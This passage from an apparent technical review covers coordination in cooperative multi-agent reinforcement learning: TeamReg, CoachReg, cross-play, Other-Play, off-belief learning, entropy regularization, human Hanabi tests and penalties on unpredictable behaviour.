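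The second method, CoachReg, trains agents to change their behaviour at the same time. Each agent's network contains four sub-policies, and during training a "coach" network that sees every observation picks one for the whole team. If $p_c$ and $p_i$ are the probabilities that the coach and agent $i$ give to the sub-policies, the agent maximises

$$J_i-\lambda_1\,\mathbb E\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_c\,\|\,p_i)\right]+\lambda_2J_i^{\text{coach}}$$

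$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two distributions differ, and $J_i^{\text{coach}}$ is the agent's expected reward when it uses the coach's choice. The coach learns to make choices that earn high rewards and that the agents can predict. After training, the agents choose their sub-policies without the coach. *Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Barde, 2023), a thesis that includes this work, defines coordination in terms of predictability, synchronicity and coherence.

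Roy and colleagues used four simulated tasks. Spread is a version of Simple Spread, the landmark task. In Bounce, two agents joined by a spring position themselves so that a falling ball bounces off the spring towards a target. In Compromise, two agents are also joined by a spring, but each earns reward only at its own landmark. In Chase, two agents corner a faster prey. The team tried 50 settings for each method and task, then retrained the best with ten seeds. The table gives the average reward for the full methods and for versions that keep only part of each.

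| Task | MADDPG | Prediction only ($\lambda_2=0$) | TeamReg | Sub-policies without a coach | CoachReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 159 | 183 | 216 | 221 | 210 |
| Bounce | 4.0 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| Compromise | 18.1 | 12.9 | 8.8 | 18.4 | 31.1 |
| Chase | 834 | 946 | 917 | 722 | 949 |

In Spread, TeamReg clearly beat MADDPG, and its agents predicted each other better than agents trained only to predict. In Bounce, TeamReg's gain of 1.8 was smaller than its standard error of about 2.1, although Roy and colleagues also count this as a significant improvement. In Compromise, TeamReg halved the reward. CoachReg did well in all four tasks, although in Spread the sub-policies were enough without a coach. In a football game with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, only CoachReg reliably learned to score, but its average return was just 0.088.

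### Good teams that fail with strangers

TeamReg makes agents predictable to the teammates they trained with, but not necessarily to anyone else. Most cooperative training uses self-play, in which a team trains and is tested together, so its members can settle on any convention that works among themselves.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two agents each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both receive its value, and otherwise they receive nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9. A team trained by self-play learns to choose one of the nine and receives 1. A second team, trained separately, is equally likely to learn any of the nine, so an agent from the first team paired with one from the second receives only 1/9 on average.

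The cross-play test measures this by exchanging partners between training runs. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the joint policies from two runs, the cross-play score is

$$XP(\pi_A,\pi_B)=\tfrac12\left[J(\pi_A^1,\pi_B^2)+J(\pi_B^1,\pi_A^2)\right]$$

where the superscripts mark the first and second player and $J$ is the expected reward. A large gap between self-play and cross-play scores means that the agents rely on conventions specific to their own training run. Researchers call the goal of closing this gap zero-shot coordination. The agents' designers may agree on a learning algorithm in advance, but the agents have never met.

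Hanabi, a card game with hidden hands and limited hints, is the usual test. A team scores up to 25 points by playing cards of each colour in order. Hu and colleagues trained 12 teams with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then a leading method for the game. Agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they trained with (self-play) and 2.52 with partners from other teams (cross-play). In one mismatched pair, the first agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second.

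### Other-Play

Other-Play, the remedy that Hu and colleagues proposed, prevents agents from relying on arbitrary labels. The designer lists the game's symmetries $\Phi$, which are ways of relabelling it that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, these are all the ways of swapping the nine equal levers. During training, each agent plays with a partner whose labels have been shuffled at random:

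$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

A policy that always picks the third lever now earns 1/9 on average, because shuffling makes its partner equally likely to pick any of the nine. The 0.9 lever has no equivalent, so both agents can find it and earn 0.9 every time. Agents trained by self-play would reject that lever because the others pay more.

In Hanabi, swapping colours does not change the game, so Hu and colleagues shuffled the colours separately for each agent. They also tested an extra task in which agents predict whether a card is playable.

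| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play greatly improved cross-play performance and barely reduced self-play performance. The card prediction task alone improved cross-play slightly more than Other-Play did, so the best result was not due entirely to Other-Play.

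The method's two main limits are that the designer must know the symmetries and that agents can still form conventions that do not depend on them. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that agents trained with Other-Play tend to hint a card's rank to mean "play this", and their partners often play the card without knowing its colour. A partner who did not share this convention would learn only the rank from the hint.

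### Off-belief learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, remove such conventions by controlling how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. The agent assumes that everyone has so far followed a fixed policy $\pi_0$, but will follow the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on. If $h$ is what the agent has seen and done, the new policy is

$$\pi_1(a\mid h)=\frac{e^{Q^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(a\mid h)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(b\mid h)/\tau}}$$

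Here, $Q^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}$ is the expected reward under these two assumptions, and $\tau$ is the temperature. Suppose $\pi_0$ acts at random and a partner reveals that a card is green. A random player would be equally likely to give that hint whether or not the card was playable, so the agent learns only that the card is green. It can still give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on the facts they reveal.

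A given $\pi_0$ and temperature determine a unique policy. At the last move, $\pi_0$ fixes the agent's beliefs and the rules fix the rewards, so the softmax formula gives one set of probabilities. Those probabilities fix the values at the previous move, and so on back to the start. In principle, separate training runs therefore produce the same policy, although neural networks only approximate it.

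In Hanabi, the policy without conventions scored 20.92 in self-play, about three points less than SAD. The designer can then use this policy as the next $\pi_0$, so that agents begin to draw inferences from each other's choices, but all draw the same ones. The paper reports significantly higher cross-play scores than earlier methods, especially after several rounds. Unlike Other-Play, the method does not need a list of symmetries.

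### More randomness during training

A simpler approach has since outperformed both on the Hanabi cross-play test. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained agents using ordinary independent PPO with an unusually large bonus for random actions, then made each agent always take its most probable action after training. With a bonus weight of 0.05, separately trained agents achieved nearly perfect cross-play, and the paper reports that they outperformed all the earlier specialised algorithms.

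Raising the bonus weight makes agents' choices more random, like raising the temperature of a softmax. Forkel and colleagues prove that above some threshold weight, an idealised version of the learning rule reaches the same joint policy from any start, and that this policy treats symmetric actions alike. In one of their games, two agents earn 2 each if both choose the first action or both choose the second, −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 1 if either chooses the third. Below the threshold, one run can settle on the first action and another on the second, so agents from different runs can miscoordinate when paired. Solving the softmax equations for this game gives a threshold of about 1.10. At a weight of 1.2, agents choose the third action 44 per cent of the time and each of the others 28 per cent. If they then always take their most probable action, they both choose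 the third and earn a safe reward of 1.

The same method can fail in the lever game. At a weight of 0.3, the equations again have one solution, but agents choose each of the nine equal levers about 10.0 per cent of the time and the 0.9 lever only 9.6 per cent. If they then take their most probable action, nine levers are tied and the agents have no way to agree on one. They earn 0.11 on average, while Other-Play earns 0.9. Forkel and colleagues prove that their method also misses the best symmetric policy in a toy game of their own. In Yokai, a newer cooperative game, a bonus large enough to make all the runs agree produced extremely poor play.

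### Other implementations and other methods

Cross-play usually pairs runs of the same code, but real partners may be written by programmers who implement an algorithm differently. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters for Other-Play in Yokai. They built 22 versions with different networks and training settings, trained eight seeds of each, and kept the 11 versions that scored at least 5 in self-play. The average cross-play score was 4.89 for agents from the same version and 4.85 for agents from different versions.

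This is encouraging, since implementation details can greatly change a learning algorithm's score. But one team wrote all the versions, so the test does not show what happens when someone misunderstands the specification. Wolski and colleagues also tested only one game and deferred off-belief learning to later work.

Partners may also use a different method. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) includes tests with such partners, and *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) has agents adapt their strategy to the partner they meet. Other recent work gives agents more information to coordinate with. If all ten levers gave a reward of 1, agents trained with Other-Play would have no way to tell them apart. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by letting agents see where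 their partner's attention is directed. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), language models write policies as short programs in separate runs, and a critic checks each program against a written specification. The specification must be precise enough that programs approved separately will work together.

### Tests with people

Cross-play between programs is a poor substitute for testing with people. In 2020, Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85 per cent of games, although that agent had scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random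 seed.

Later agents learned from records of human play. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared two of them with experts who had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Both agents did better than the experts when paired with a range of unfamiliar players. The experts did better with other experts, although there were few games in each group. The comparison may also understate experts' ability, because advanced players rarely play the two-player version and many prefer regular partners to refine a strategy with.

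Testing agents with people is expensive and hard to repeat. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*) therefore trained stand-in players on a large set of human games and host them for other researchers to test against. They released only 3,079 games, to encourage methods that need little human data. They describe coordination with people as a significant open challenge. A good score with a stand-in would not guarantee a good score with a person.

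### Penalising unpredictable paths

A person sharing a road or a corridor with an agent mainly needs to know where it will go next. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, measure this with the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next state given the states so far. If $P_\pi(x,y)$ is the probability of moving from state $x$ to state $y$ under policy $\pi$, the entropy rate $\bar h^\pi$ is the long-run average of

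$$-\sum_yP_\pi(x,y)\ln P_\pi(x,y)$$

and the agent maximises

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_t\gamma^tr_t\right]-k\bar h^\pi$$

A step with a certain outcome contributes 0, and one with two equally likely outcomes contributes 0.69. Suppose a robot can earn 10 on a route where every step has two equally likely outcomes, or 9.5 on a fully predictable route. It should take the predictable route if $k$ is above $0.5/0.69\approx0.72$.

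In practice, the method estimates the uncertainty that remains after the agent chooses its action. This makes learning easier, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that any deterministic policy that minimises this estimate also minimises the true entropy rate. But the estimate leaves out randomness in the agent's own choices. If the result of every action were fully predictable, an agent that chose its actions at random would receive no penalty.

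On a simulated motorway, agents with the penalty slowed down and stopped overtaking. With $k=1$, they earned less per step than ordinary PPO, but their episodes lasted longer, so their average reward was higher (20.9 compared with 18.9). On a roundabout, a strongly penalised agent drove through at a constant high speed. It was much more predictable than the others, but its average reward was only 18.0, while another agent earned 29.3.

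These experiments train one agent at a time, so they do not show whether the penalty works among several learners. In a team, the agent's model of what happens next would have to include partners whose policies keep changing. An agent might also reduce its penalty by avoiding its partners, which would make it more predictable but less useful.

A low entropy rate does not make agents agree on a convention either. Two agents that always pull different levers are predictable to anyone who has watched them, but they never coordinate. Adding randomness during training can make separate runs agree on a policy, while penalising randomness makes the resulting behaviour easier to forecast, so the two methods do not contradict each other.

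### Lower scores and exploitation

Predictability can therefore lower an agent's score, but how much depends on its partner. In Hanabi, the points that off-belief learning gives up depend on conventions, so an agent that will play with unfamiliar partners cannot rely on scoring those points anyway.

Exploitation is a more serious objection to predictability when interests conflict. In matching pennies, an agent that chooses heads 90 per cent of the time loses nine games in ten to an opponent who knows this. Jarne Ornia and colleagues note that designers of patrol robots sometimes maximise entropy to avoid being exploited in this way.

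In Compromise, where the agents learn together, some runs with TeamReg had one agent dragging the other around and collecting nearly all the reward. Roy and colleagues examined 150 training runs for each method and found large imbalances only under TeamReg, always with a high $\lambda_2$, the weight on being predictable. The dominated agent often discovered its own landmark later and began to pull against the dominant agent. The dominant agent's reward then fell sharply because it had never learned to compromise.

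Agents trained only to predict each other also did worse than MADDPG, so the weight on being predictable explains at most part of the shortfall. The result is not evidence against coordination in general, because CoachReg, whose coach learned from both agents' rewards, earned the highest reward in the same task.

When agents share a reward, a partner gains nothing by exploiting them, but an outsider might. Roy and colleagues warn that an attacker could influence a coordinated agent by taking over or impersonating a teammate. In games with both teammates and opponents, a designer could apply the predictability terms only to teammates, but this would offer little protection if opponents could see the same behaviour and learn to predict it.
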